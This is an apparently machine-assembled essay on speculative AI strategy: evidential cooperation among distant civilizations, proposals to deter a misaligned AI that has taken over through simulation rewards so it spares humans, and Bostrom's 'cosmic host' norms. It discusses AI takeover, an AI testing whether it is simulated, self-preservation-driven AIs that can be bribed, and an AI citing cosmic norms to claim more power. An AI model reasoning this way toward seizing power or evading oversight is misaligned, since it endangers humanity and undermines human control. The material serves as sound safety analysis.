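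If a misaligned AI takes control, humanity may have no later chance to influence how it reasons, so waiting would not help in that case. An AI that practised ECL might trade with distant civilizations instead of fighting them. It might also leave humanity a solar system to live in, but only if some of the agents it hoped to cooperate with cared specifically about the survival of civilizations like ours. Giving AI values with diminishing returns could make compromise easier, since an AI that already has a lot would lose little by giving some away. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* makes a broader case for this kind of work, arguing that some morally good traits may be about as easy to train as obedience.

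Building a particular decision theory into an AI is harder to justify. Many problems in decision theory remain open, so researchers are unlikely to find a theory they can trust with decisions this large before advanced AI arrives. A safer aim is an AI that is good at philosophy and works out which theory to use before making any choice it can't reverse.

### Correlation among the like-minded

All of this depends on our choices being evidence about what agents with different values will do. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that our choices may mainly be evidence about agents who share our values. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of other agents. If so, someone could accept the decision theory behind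 ECL and still have almost no reason to change her priorities. He makes this argument about humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. He has since said that the argument "basically holds up", though he considers other questions more important.

Jim Buhler makes a version of the same case step by step in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. (He wrote it in 2023, and says that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni makes the case better.) He argues that for two agents' decisions to match in the required way, the agents must have compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways, and have encountered similar evidence. Even one person may reason differently depending on her mood or on who presents the argument.

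Such a close match is more likely to come from similar genes, experiences or mental architecture than from coincidence. Buhler compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. The same influences also shape what an agent values, so the agents whose decisions match Alice's will tend to share her values. If any do not, she has little hope of working out what they want, and she would probably sacrifice her own aims for nothing by trying to help them.

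Suppose the objection is right and our choices are only 1% as much evidence about agents who share none of our values as about those who share all of them. With Finnveden's overlap of 18%, the results are:

| Correlation ratio | Weight on a random civilization's values | Increase due to ECL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (values make no difference) | 100% | 5.6 times |
| 1/3 (Finnveden's guess) | 45% | 2.5 times |
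| 1/10 | 26% | 1.5 times |
| 1/100 | 19% | 1.05 times |

At 1%, ECL raises the value of helping distant civilizations by 5%, much less than the uncertainty in any other input.

One reply is that Buhler compares the wrong agents. He asks whether Alice after lunch is more likely to match Alice before lunch or a random stranger who also believes in cooperating at a distance. She resembles her earlier self more, but in a large world nearly all the agents who share her values are strangers too. The ratio depends on whether those strangers match her better than strangers with other values do. They may match her better, but the lunch example doesn't show by how much.

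Uncertainty also makes a very low ratio hard to defend. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the view that values make no difference to correlation and a 90% chance to the view that only agents who share her values count. If her correlation with agents who share her values is the same on both views, her average ratio is 10%. For a ratio of 1%, she would have to be 99% sure of the second view.

Her choices would matter more if they were evidence about a very wide range of agents, but acting as if they were might not change what she does. A commenter on Finnveden's calculation points out that the extra agents might also share her values, in which case she would go on promoting those values.

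Buhler's doubt about what the other agents want is a serious problem for anyone trying to promote particular alien values, but less serious for broad measures. An AI that avoids needless conflict, for example, can benefit civilizations whose values nobody on Earth has thought of.

### Whether there is a correct correlation

Averaging over possible ratios assumes that there is a right one, and there may not be. Alice predicts how likely Bob is to cooperate if she does, and how likely he is to cooperate if she doesn't. She will do only one of these things, so the prediction for the other case never comes true or false. Two AIs could agree on every fact they can check and still disagree about such hypothetical cases, because they have learned different rules of thumb.

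Agents who both want to cooperate could fail to do so because they judge hypotheticals differently. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. Her rules of thumb suggest that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob's suggest that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and neither discovers a mistake because Alice never made the commitment, so they could repeat this indefinitely. Talking might not solve the problem, because Bob has to judge what Alice would do if he accepted her offer, and they may disagree about that too.

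Agents that observe each other could occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens, though this might also disrupt cooperation that was already working. Civilizations beyond each other's horizons can't do this. Their best hope is that the most efficient ways of predicting complicated minds are much the same everywhere, so that all sufficiently intelligent agents reach similar views about hypothetical cases. Such agreement is plausible for simple cases such as exact copies, but in harder cases the number of possible interactions may grow much faster than the number of observations they can learn from.

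Evidence may therefore be unable to settle the disagreement between Finnveden and DiGiovanni. Tests can show which decision theory a language model tends to follow, but not how much the model's choice should count as evidence about an alien's choice.

### Recommendations that survive weak correlation

At a ratio of 1%, the case for putting extra weight on reducing suffering nearly disappears. If ten times as many agents share someone's view of suffering as share all her values, those who share only that view add just 9% to the value of that work, instead of multiplying it by five. The balance between preventing AI takeover and preventing other kinds of extinction hardly changes. Under ECL, people with different hopes for the future would owe each other almost nothing, but those on the same planet can still make ordinary agreements and have ordinary reasons to keep them.

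The case for making AI treat aliens well would have to rest mainly on how much we already care about them, or on the chance that AI from Earth will meet them. If someone's values overlap with the aliens' by only 1%, ECL would double the weight she gives them, but only from 1% to 2%.

The advice about later decisions does not depend on the ratio. A bad binding commitment harms the civilization that makes it, even if that civilization's choices are not evidence about anyone else's. And if the ratio turns out to be high, a philosophically competent successor could still act on ECL with far more resources than anyone has today, as long as nobody has already made the decision for it.

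## Whether simulations could lead a misaligned AI to spare humans

An AI that had seized power might leave humans alone if it suspected it was in a simulation whose creators would reward it for doing so. The creators could be a civilization that had kept control of its own AI and wanted to protect people elsewhere who had lost control of theirs.

### From deterrence to payment

Rolf Nelson proposed the idea in 2007, on a mailing list and a blog, as "AI deterrence". People would publicly promise that, if they ended up with a friendly AI, it would recreate the rogue AI they might have built instead, give the copy the same observations, and shut it down if it turned on the humans. In his post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson cites a similar case in philosophy, in which Dr Evil learns that he may be a duplicate who will be tortured unless he gives in. Elga concluded, with some discomfort,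 that Dr Evil should give in. Nelson admitted that no human would change course for such an argument, but thought an AI might.

Bostrom called the idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He also drafted a paper on a related use of acausal trade. The Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford, described this work as part of a "Hail Mary" approach in case nobody learns to control AI in time.

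*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives the most detailed version, which relies on reward more than punishment. A civilization that has aligned its AI and settled much of space runs many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. Each simulation can fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over. To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave the humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, and rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is simulated. The simulators reveal themselves to an AI that passes and give it 10 real planets, while one that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

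Once it has rewritten its code, the AI may conquer the rest of the universe. If it is not simulated, it will eventually work that out, but by then it will be unable to harm the people on Earth.

### The price of a planet

Let *q* be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation of this kind, and let *R* be the number of planets on offer. Sparing the humans costs the AI one planet if it is in the real world and gains it *R* planets if it is simulated. An AI that values every planet equally should therefore accept if *qR* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means that

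*q* > 1 / (*R* + 1).

For 10 planets the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. For a million planets it is about one in a million.

The threshold also depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose that an unsimulated AI could take 10²² planets, and that a simulated one gets practically nothing if it fails the test:

| How the AI values planets | Credence needed if the reward is 10 planets | Credence needed if the reward is 1,000 planets |
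|---|---|---|
| Each is worth as much as the last | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Value grows as the square root of the number | About 1 in 600 billion | About 1 in 6 trillion |
| Value grows as the square of the number | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

An AI that values each additional planet less than the last loses very little by giving up one planet in 10²², but gains a lot by having ten instead of none, so it accepts the trade even if it thinks it is very unlikely to be in a simulation. An AI that values each additional planet more than the last would need to be almost certain that it was simulated.

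Nelson had in mind an AI that is easy to satisfy. In his example, it scores 1 if it takes over completely and 0.999 if it leaves people reasonable autonomy. Suppose the AI has probability *q* of being in a simulation, where it would score 0 for turning on the humans. Turning on them is then worth 1 − *q* on average, while restraint is worth 0.999 whether or not the AI is in a simulation. Restraint is therefore the better choice if *q* exceeds 0.001.

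The AI's credence that it is in a simulation should depend on how often civilizations align their AI. Suppose a share *s* of them succeed, and each of these runs *n* simulated takeovers. There are then *sn* simulated takeovers for every 1 − *s* real ones. An AI that values planets equally should accept if *snR* is greater than 1 − *s*, where *R* is the number of planets handed out per simulation. If 1% of civilizations succeed, each must hand out more than 99 planets in total. If one in a million succeeds, each must hand out about a million, still a negligible share of 10²² planets.

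For such an AI, a million simulations that offer 10 planets each are no better than one that offers 10 million. Matolcsi would still run many, because the first AI to take over might not calculate expected value perfectly, and the number of simulations might sway it.

An AI that spared Earth could lose much more than a planet, because turning the whole Earth into a factory might be the fastest way to start settling space, and leaving people alive could cause a delay. On Ord's figures, each year of delay means losing about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi allows for up to one part in 100 million, in case aliens are also expanding. To make up for a loss that large with a 1% success rate, each successful civilization would have to give up about a millionth of everything it owned. If only one civilization in a billion succeeded, each successful one would have to give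 up ten times what it owned.

### Whether survivors would pay enough

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued against earlier versions of this proposal in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). Some of his arguments are about people who ask for too much. If they ask for half the universe and offer only 1% of it as a reward, the AI gets 51% by cooperating and 100% by refusing. Matolcsi agrees, which is why he asks the AI for only one planet and offers it ten in return.

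Soares made a more serious objection in the comments on his essay. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of survival without believing that it survives in 20% of the branches of a many-worlds universe. She may not know whether disaster is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If survival would take 75 independent coincidences, each with even odds, the surviving branches have a total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Humans in those branches would have to give up about 4 × 10²² stars for each star they wanted to buy in the doomed branches, which is roughly the number of stars in the reachable universe.

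He later explained that 2⁻⁷⁵ is the point at which survivors can no longer trade for even one star, and that he had not meant it as an estimate of humanity's chances. Still, his best guess was that if Earth is now doomed, it would take more than 75 coincidences to save it.

Matolcsi replied that the civilizations rewarding the AI for sparing humans need not have branched off from ours recently. They could include a human civilization that took a different path 200 years ago, as long as its people were also unsure whether they would survive and made similar plans. Soares agrees that 75 coincidences starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, since they could change who was born. But civilizations that branched off earlier have far more doomed worlds to rescue, and less reason to choose ours.

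Matolcsi also thought the objection conflicted with Soares's own career in AI risk. Whether a given researcher was ever born depended on a little quantum luck. If that researcher's work cuts the risk by even one part in ten billion, luck must affect the outcome far more than the 2⁻⁷⁵ figure implies. Soares answered that it makes sense to work on a problem whose outcome is physically settled, as long as nobody knows what that outcome is. That is a fair defence of working on AI risk, but it doesn't show that humanity survives in so small a share of branches.

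Another objection was that survivors could not know which AI to reward. One doomed world might have an AI that wants paperclips, while the next has one that wants gold obelisks. But simulators can rerun the creation of AI many times and let whatever emerges use its reward as it likes. If obelisk-builders carry out 1% of real takeovers, they should carry out about 1% of simulated ones, so each kind of AI faces the same odds as before. Soares conceded this point after a private discussion with Matolcsi.

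He also suspected that survivors would rather keep the planets for themselves, since he thinks one large flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi replied that a small minority could provide the planets, and that he intends to be part of that minority. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and see that some humans meant to do this.

Wei Dai doubts that such a promise binds anyone. He compares it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai replies that such a vow seems cheap only because people value extra money less the more they have, whereas future utilitarians will value every planet equally. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody keeps the promise, the expected number of simulations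 halves, and the reward would have to double to make up for it.

Soares still thinks the simulations are an unnecessary complication. If an AI would spare humans in exchange for something, aliens who met it could openly buy the humans, or stored copies of their minds. The buyers would then decide what happened to them, and Soares expects the result to be strange more often than pleasant. Matolcsi replies that simulations could also protect people in regions where no friendly aliens ever arrive.

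### What a young AI would have to believe

The AI might be able to tell that it is in the real world, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reality contains far more computing power than the AI runs on, and a plausible history of how the AI came to exist. If the AI made a superhumanly clever stock trade, a billion human-level trades might follow within a day, and these would be very hard to fake in a simulation.

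These clues would expose a simulation built by today's AI companies, but Matolcsi assumes the simulators would have the resources of many galaxies. If software proved unconvincing, they could let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky. They could also tamper with the AI's reasoning, though he is unsure whether that would be ethical. An AI that starts investigating whether it is in a simulation immediately fails the simulators' test, so they don't have to fake an entire universe.

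All this requires an AI to make a permanent decision when it is least equipped to do so. To guarantee that no successor will harm humans, it must first solve the alignment problem for itself. It also cannot predict in any detail what civilizations millions of years older would do. That would prevent ordinary acausal trade, because the older civilizations would know that the AI's early choices did not depend on whether they kept their word. Simulation avoids part of the problem, since the AI needs only a rough probability that it is being tested. But if it waits until it can estimate that probability well, it may discover that it is not simulated. An updateless AI might spare humans even then, because it follows the policy that looked best before it found out, but few people would count on the first AI that seizes power to be updateless.

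The offer also does little to prevent killing during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but losing a few planets from a reward of ten would not deter an AI that valued all planets equally. If violence raised an unsimulated AI's chance of winning 10²² planets by only one in a billion, the expected gain would be 10¹³ planets.

Other simulators may want something other than mercy for humans. Soares asks why they would not reward the AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks descendants of humans have an unusually good reason to simulate Earth at this moment, and that the AI would think of them first. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson's list of weaknesses in his own argument, includes the possibility that other simulation arguments would outweigh it. A victorious AI could also simulate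 its earlier self and reward the copies that showed no mercy. Matolcsi answers that it would have to offer more than humanity would. Some people would give many planets to save one Earth, which an AI that values planets equally would not do.

The AIs that are easiest to deter are also the easiest for others to bribe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that AIs that want things like reward or continued deployment are often so easy to satisfy that people trying to seize power, or other misaligned AIs, could win them over. They might even respond to incentives from actors with no direct access to them.

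Ethical limits on the simulators could also help an AI work out that it is not in one of their simulations. Matolcsi would only create minds that would eventually be glad to exist. A permanently miserable AI might infer that nobody with this principle had made it, and that it was therefore free to kill humans. He accepts this gap in the scheme because he thinks the principle matters more.

### Simulations run for trade

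Tom Davidson's *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026) gives a more general reason to think simulators would be watching. Our period comes just before civilization can lock in deals, so a simulation of it would show who ends up with power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even simulators who ran it for entertainment could sell that information to neighbours who wanted to trade.

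Wei Dai replied that nobody has a decision theory free of serious flaws, so nobody can be confident that acausal trade happens. He notes that no one considered updateless approaches for about the first half century of decision theory, and he no longer fully endorses them himself. Simulators might use a theory that rejects such trade, or find that arranging it takes too many resources. Davidson thinks that a few powerful agents with a suitable theory would be enough, and that even causal decision theory allows trade based on simulations.

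Dai also raises the problem of free-riding. A large world contains too many civilizations for anyone to simulate them all, so traders could simulate only a sample. A civilization could then give nothing and still benefit from what others gave to civilizations of its type. If enough did so, trade would collapse. Davidson answers that if every civilization simulates a million others, each is simulated about a million times on average. Each simulator could then reward only the civilizations it saw being generous to their own simulations. Davidson leaves open whether civilizations could reach that arrangement.

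If Davidson is right, a young AI has more reason to think someone is studying its choices. But it would not know whether those observers cared about humans, since they might only want to learn what trades the AI would accept.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks civilizations would do better to work out norms that nearly everyone could accept than to focus on bargains between pairs of simulators. They can reason about each other with arguments and proofs, which take much less computation than nested simulations. He expects the norms to resemble ordinary human ones, such as asking for consent before crossing someone's boundaries. But he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey them automatically, so he does not offer them as a solution to AI risk.

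### Earth without the rest of the future

Even if the scheme worked, humanity would keep one planet, and a misaligned AI would take the rest of the reachable universe. Matolcsi calls that a huge tragedy for anyone who thinks more resources allow more good. A total utilitarian should not want to fund the scheme, because it gives up ten or more planets in successful worlds to save one in a failed world. Matolcsi supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

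An AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish a limited task, might give up more. Matolcsi proposes guaranteeing survival to a simulated AI that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity, with a 50% chance for one that merely spares humans and at most 25% for one that harms them unnecessarily. Under this policy, an unsimulated AI facing the same choice might return the whole future to humanity, or it might conquer the universe and simulate copies of its early self, letting them all survive. Matolcsi does not know which it would prefer.

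The effect on present priorities depends on what someone values. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a lower chance that an AI takeover kills everyone makes preventing a takeover less urgent relative to, say, preventing a pandemic. Matolcsi thinks his argument is a strong case against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%. But he also agrees with an estimate that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions. For someone who cares about the long-term future, being spared changes almost nothing, because humans would keep only one planet in 10²².

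People would need to do very little now, since only a successful civilization could run the simulations. They can say that they would support keeping the bargain, as Matolcsi has. One commenter advised him to promise only to think carefully about it later, because acausal trade might have dangers that nobody yet understands. Matolcsi worries that after a million years of safety his future self would decide that the planets were too much to give up. In 2007 Nelson suggested that people promise to ask a future AI which promise they should have made. They would then keep that promise if it broke no ethical rules and used no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources.

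## Whether AI should follow the norms of other civilizations

Powerful beings elsewhere might want an AI built on Earth to do more than spare humans. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers what else they might want and argues that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build AI that respects those wishes. The text is an unfinished draft in bullet points, and he hedges most of its claims.

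Bostrom used to put more stress on human interests. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he called it crucial to give a superintelligence human-friendly motivations. In *Hail Mary, value porosity, and utility diversification* (2014), he explored an AI that would want to follow other superintelligences in the multiverse, and he discussed filters for picking out the ones friendly to humans. He now warns that caring only about humans and other creatures on Earth, or insisting that our own norms prevail at all costs, may be both objectionable and unwise.

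### Why there might be a host with norms

The cosmic host could consist of galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, because there are several ways it could. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. A powerful god would fit the definition, and so might a superintelligence that humans build later. He doesn't rely on there being other civilizations in the observable universe, which he thinks is arguably unlikely. Such a broad definition makes it easier to argue that a host exists than to say what it is like, since a host of distant galactic civilizations might have nothing in common with a host consisting of one simulator.

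The host might also influence places it cannot reach, through acausal trade with anyone there who cares what happens in the places it controls. Even a host that could intervene directly might hold back. Bostrom imagines parents who could inject their child with a serum that would make the child choose to take over the family farm. They might refuse to use it out of respect for the child's freedom, but still hope the child chooses the farm.

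Shared norms could arise because advanced civilizations come to want similar things, perhaps after long use of AI advisers. For all anyone knows, even misaligned AIs across the universe nearly all end up with the same wrong goal. Civilizations that want different things could still agree on rules, either by meeting or by predicting one another. Similarly, two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

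### What Bostrom recommends

The self-interested reason to respect such norms is that the host may affect us or things we care about. Bostrom suggests three possible moral reasons. Cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. The host might know more than we do about right and wrong. Ordinary reasons for deference might also apply. For example, if everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger has some reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it.

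He concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates widely and uses for its own purposes only the share of resources that cosmic norms allow. Influence over those norms might be allotted per person, per civilization or per joule of energy, and he thinks we should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. He suggests we should be humble about our methods too, since a hard maximizing mindset might itself be wrong.

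He thinks the host would probably care more about how cooperative the AI is than about what it wants. An AI satisfied with modest resources can easily share the rest, and it might be easier to build than one fully aligned with human wishes. Modest resources seem to satisfy human values too, since most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. The host might therefore want us to solve the alignment problem if failure would produce AIs with competing and insatiable goals. But if misaligned AIs everywhere share one goal and make up most of the host, it might prefer that we fail.

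Bostrom introduced the cosmic host in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022). He suggested there that we might also want AI to cherish its parents and look after us in our old age, though "a little might go a long way".

Whether the host would want us to delay superintelligence depends on three effects:

- **Lost time** seems to matter little, because a century is nothing on a cosmic scale.
- **The chance of never building it** seems to matter a lot. A superintelligence could work out cosmic norms and act on them far better than humans can, so the host may want one here. Most delays leave more time for extinction or permanent stagnation to prevent that.
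- **The AI's character** also matters, but Bostrom cannot tell which way delay would push it. More time might help people solve alignment, yet he is unsure whether an aligned AI would suit the host better than an unaligned one.

He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, world leaders ban anyone from running advanced models. The first would probably end on its own as competitors catch up, while the second could create agencies and attitudes that keep extending it. He infers that, other things being equal, the host would dislike delays that significantly raise the chance of superintelligence never being built.

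A pause may also change the odds that AI is cooperative. Suppose the host values a cooperative AI at +1, a hostile one at −1 and none at 0. If AI built now has a 60% chance of being cooperative and a 40% chance of being hostile, the expected value is 0.2. Now suppose a long pause adds a 10% chance that nobody ever builds AI, but raises the chance of cooperation to 70% if somebody does. The expected value is then 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.36, so the host should prefer the pause. The effect of a pause on the odds of cooperation, which Bostrom leaves open, can therefore outweigh the added risk that AI is never built, which he feels able to judge.

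### Five assumptions

For cosmic norms to guide the design of an AI, it is not enough for a host to exist. The argument also needs most or all of the following:

1. **Rationality.** Advanced civilizations have preferences and pursue them in ways that others could predict. Intelligence need not work like this. An ant colony solves hard problems although nothing in it weighs up policies.
2. **Coordination.** Enough of them can settle on common rules, despite enormous distances or a complete lack of contact.
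3. **Stable, large-scale preferences.** They care, and go on caring, about what happens far from home. Some may be indifferent, or may refuse on principle to interfere.
4. **Authority.** Their rules give us a moral or self-interested reason to comply.
5. **Discoverability.** A superintelligence could find out what the rules are. Thought alone may not be enough, since it might take telescopes to learn whether the host exists at all.

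Moderate doubt about each of the five assumptions greatly lowers the probability that all of them are true. If each has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each has a 90% chance, the result is 59%, and if each has a 50% chance, it is 3%.

The assumptions tend to be true together, though, so multiplying their separate probabilities understates the chance that all five are true. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced minds everywhere think in much the same way. If they do, each assumption independently has a 95% chance of being true, and if they don't, each has a 45% chance. Each assumption then has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 40%, compared with 17% from multiplying. Someone who learned that the first four were true should raise her confidence in the fifth from 70%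 to 93%.

The assumptions can also work against each other. If failed AIs everywhere share one goal, they can easily agree, but it is hard to see why their agreement should bind anyone morally. A lone god or simulator has nobody to coordinate with, so the coordination step is unnecessary for that kind of host. The 17% and 40% figures are illustrations, and an actual estimate would have to treat each kind of host separately.

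### Three routes to shared norms

Civilizations that meet could develop rules much as neighbours on Earth do, by dealing with each other repeatedly and retaliating against cheats. Most will never meet, because they lie outside one another's reachable universes. For two civilizations 100 million light years apart, a question and its answer take at least 200 million years, so retaliation is slow. Neither can easily check what the other does deep inside its own territory, so the rules might cover only conduct at the border. If one side is much stronger, it can give orders, and the weaker side's obedience would not show that the two share a norm.

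A civilization might influence places it does not govern, as great powers influence client states. Bostrom compares this to a company in which a worker deals only with a junior manager. The worker still has reason to consider what the senior manager wants, because the junior manager has to. Similarly, a powerful civilization might protect only neighbours that ban cruelty to digital minds, and those neighbours might then impose the ban on their own neighbours.

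A civilization can spread this rule to its neighbours only if promises hold for millions of years, it has something the neighbours want, and persuasion takes fewer resources than conquest. The rule may also weaken as it spreads. If each civilization has a 90% chance of passing it on intact, the rule has about a 35% chance of surviving ten steps.

Civilizations that reason alike might adopt the same rules without any contact, as in evidential cooperation in large worlds. This fails if their decisions are only weakly correlated or if they use incompatible decision theories. Even if their decisions are strongly correlated, they might not settle on the same rules, because many compromises can be stable in Treutlein's model. Any rules that very different minds could reach independently would probably be very general, such as avoiding needless conflict.

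Contact would therefore tend to produce rules about borders, and influence would tend to produce rules that suit the strong. Correlated reasoning would produce broad principles. Much of the case for a host depends on the possibility that the universe is very large, but nearly all the civilizations in such a universe would be unable to contact us. Only correlated reasoning and acausal trade could connect us to them, and these are the most speculative mechanisms. Simulators are the exception because they could act on our world directly.

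### Guessing at unknown norms

In 1956 the lawyer Andrew Haley proposed a "metalaw" for dealing with aliens, under which, as Time magazine reported, humans should treat other beings as those beings desire to be treated. *Metalaw* (Bohlander 2021) recounts how later writers used thermodynamics, technology, economics and altruism to fill in the details. *Xenology* records an objection from the space law specialist George S. Robinson, who asked who decides what harms another kind of being. Humans would be applying a human standard if they decided, and would lose part of their say if the aliens did.

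Bostrom thinks we can at least guess that cosmic norms include avoiding harm to things the host is likely to care about, looking for cooperation that benefits everyone, and being modest and willing to learn. Most people would call this good behaviour whether or not a host exists, so following these norms would sacrifice little and change few decisions.

His more distinctive guess is that we should secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) instead assumes that old civilizations probably exist or have existed and have developed morally, and suggests learning from what they evidently don't do. They don't seem to colonize everything or build on the scale of whole galaxies, so perhaps we shouldn't either. The inference is weak, because the sky would look the same if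 nobody were there. Still, two sympathetic attempts to guess the norms lead to conflicting advice on whether to settle the universe, the decision where cosmic norms would matter most.

The best reply is that people don't need to know the norms now. As with ECL, they can leave the question to a better-informed successor. Bostrom points out that this works only if the successor is inclined to follow the norms it discovers, so people today would still have to decide how much deference to those norms to build into it.

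### Who would speak for the host

An instruction to obey beings whom nobody can question gives power to whoever claims to know what they want. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), by a religious transhumanist, already presents Bostrom's draft as evidence that people who expect humans to merge with AI cannot coherently be atheists. A company could claim that the cosmic host opposes regulation, while its opponents claim that it demands a ban. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. He is writing about utilitarianism, but people who believed that the host wanted such a universe could take the same risk.

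Of all those who might claim to speak for cosmic norms, the AI would be the most worrying. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better than humans at discovering these norms, so humans could not check what it reported. A misaligned AI that wanted more power could claim that the norms required it to have more, and an honest but mistaken AI might do as much damage.

Bostrom partly answers this by saying that we clearly can't ignore local norms and may have to act like diplomats when they conflict with cosmic ones. A stricter rule would be safer. An AI's beliefs about cosmic norms could make it more restrained, but could never justify something that ordinary law and morality forbid. The AI could then leave distant resources alone in case others have a claim to them, but it could not seize power on the host's behalf. This rule would remove most of the danger, but also much of what is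 new in the proposal, because people with no interest in the host would also want an AI to refuse to put the host's wishes above humans' basic interests.

That refusal could matter if the host were hostile to humanity. Bostrom reassures the host that an AI aligned with it would shut itself down if the host preferred the AI not to exist, but he does not consider what the AI would do if the host preferred that humanity not exist. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes aliens who place great value on civilizations in general, and who might destroy ours because they expected its expansion to wipe out others. They would have a moral reason, possibly a good one, and an AI that deferred to them completely would help them destroy humanity.

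### Power and moral authority

The host is by definition whoever's preferences prevail, which does not make those preferences right. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) suggests that even if most advanced species gave up worldly gain like monks, accidents with carelessly designed superintelligence could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. The strongest members of the host might be products of such accidents.

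In 2022, Bostrom raised the worry that norms shaped by the powerful might not protect the weak. He replied that they still can, for instance because an elite faction needed popular support against its rivals, or because some powerful people were kind. He added that a society that adopted the norm "might makes right" would not make cruelty permissible, because what our word "wrong" refers to may not depend on what people in that society mean by their word.

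The second reply also applies to the host. If a cruel society cannot change what "wrong" means for us, neither can a cruel host, and its norms would bind us only if our own morality gave us a reason to respect them. Sometimes it might, as when the passenger should leave the window open because his companions have to breathe the air, regardless of how strong they are. But civilizations beyond the horizon share no such space with us, and what we do with our galaxies affects them only if they happen to care about it.

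Superior knowledge would be a better reason to defer. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, beings who understand everything else better than we do may understand those better too. But they might not do what they know is right, so the preferences that prevail among the host might not reflect its moral knowledge.

A host that could reward or punish us would still give us a self-interested reason to comply, whatever its moral standing. Bostrom notes that some of the reasons to comply depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilization might no longer have. An AI that respected cosmic norms only out of caution might stop once it learned enough to be sure that nobody could enforce them.

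## Statistical models of how common expanding civilizations are

AI from Earth may one day meet other civilizations, and the odds depend on how many civilizations expand. Researchers estimate this number mainly from two facts: humanity appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and no region of the sky looks as if a civilization has transformed it.

The second fact is the source of the Fermi paradox. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, and ships could cross a galaxy in a tiny fraction of the time galaxies have existed, so it can seem that another civilization should have reached us by now.

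### Dissolving the paradox

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from overconfidence. The usual estimate, the Drake equation, multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Entering a single best guess for each factor often gives a large number of civilizations. But the chance that life begins is uncertain by many powers of ten, so the paper replaces the guesses with probability distributions.

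The average number of civilizations can be high even when there is a large chance that none exist. Suppose, for illustration, that civilizations are equally likely to arise once per 10¹⁸ stars or once per 10²⁶. The observable universe would contain about 10,000 of them in the first case and almost certainly none in the second. The average is about 5,000, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. Under the distributions Sandberg and his colleagues used, the median number of civilizations we could now contact is 0.3, and there is a 38% chance that the observable universe contains fewer than one. These figures don't account for the fact that we have seen no alien civilizations, which makes it more likely still that they are rare.

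### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reach a very different answer. In their model, expanding or "grabby" civilizations start at random places, spread in all directions at the same speed, visibly change whatever they take, and stop only where they meet each other. No civilization like ours can arise inside their territory. The model has three parameters: an exponent for how the chance of a new civilization rises with time, a birth rate, and an expansion speed.

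The power law comes from a 1983 model by Brandon Carter. In it, life must pass *n* "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. (Cancer researchers use the same formula, since a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.) With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilization.

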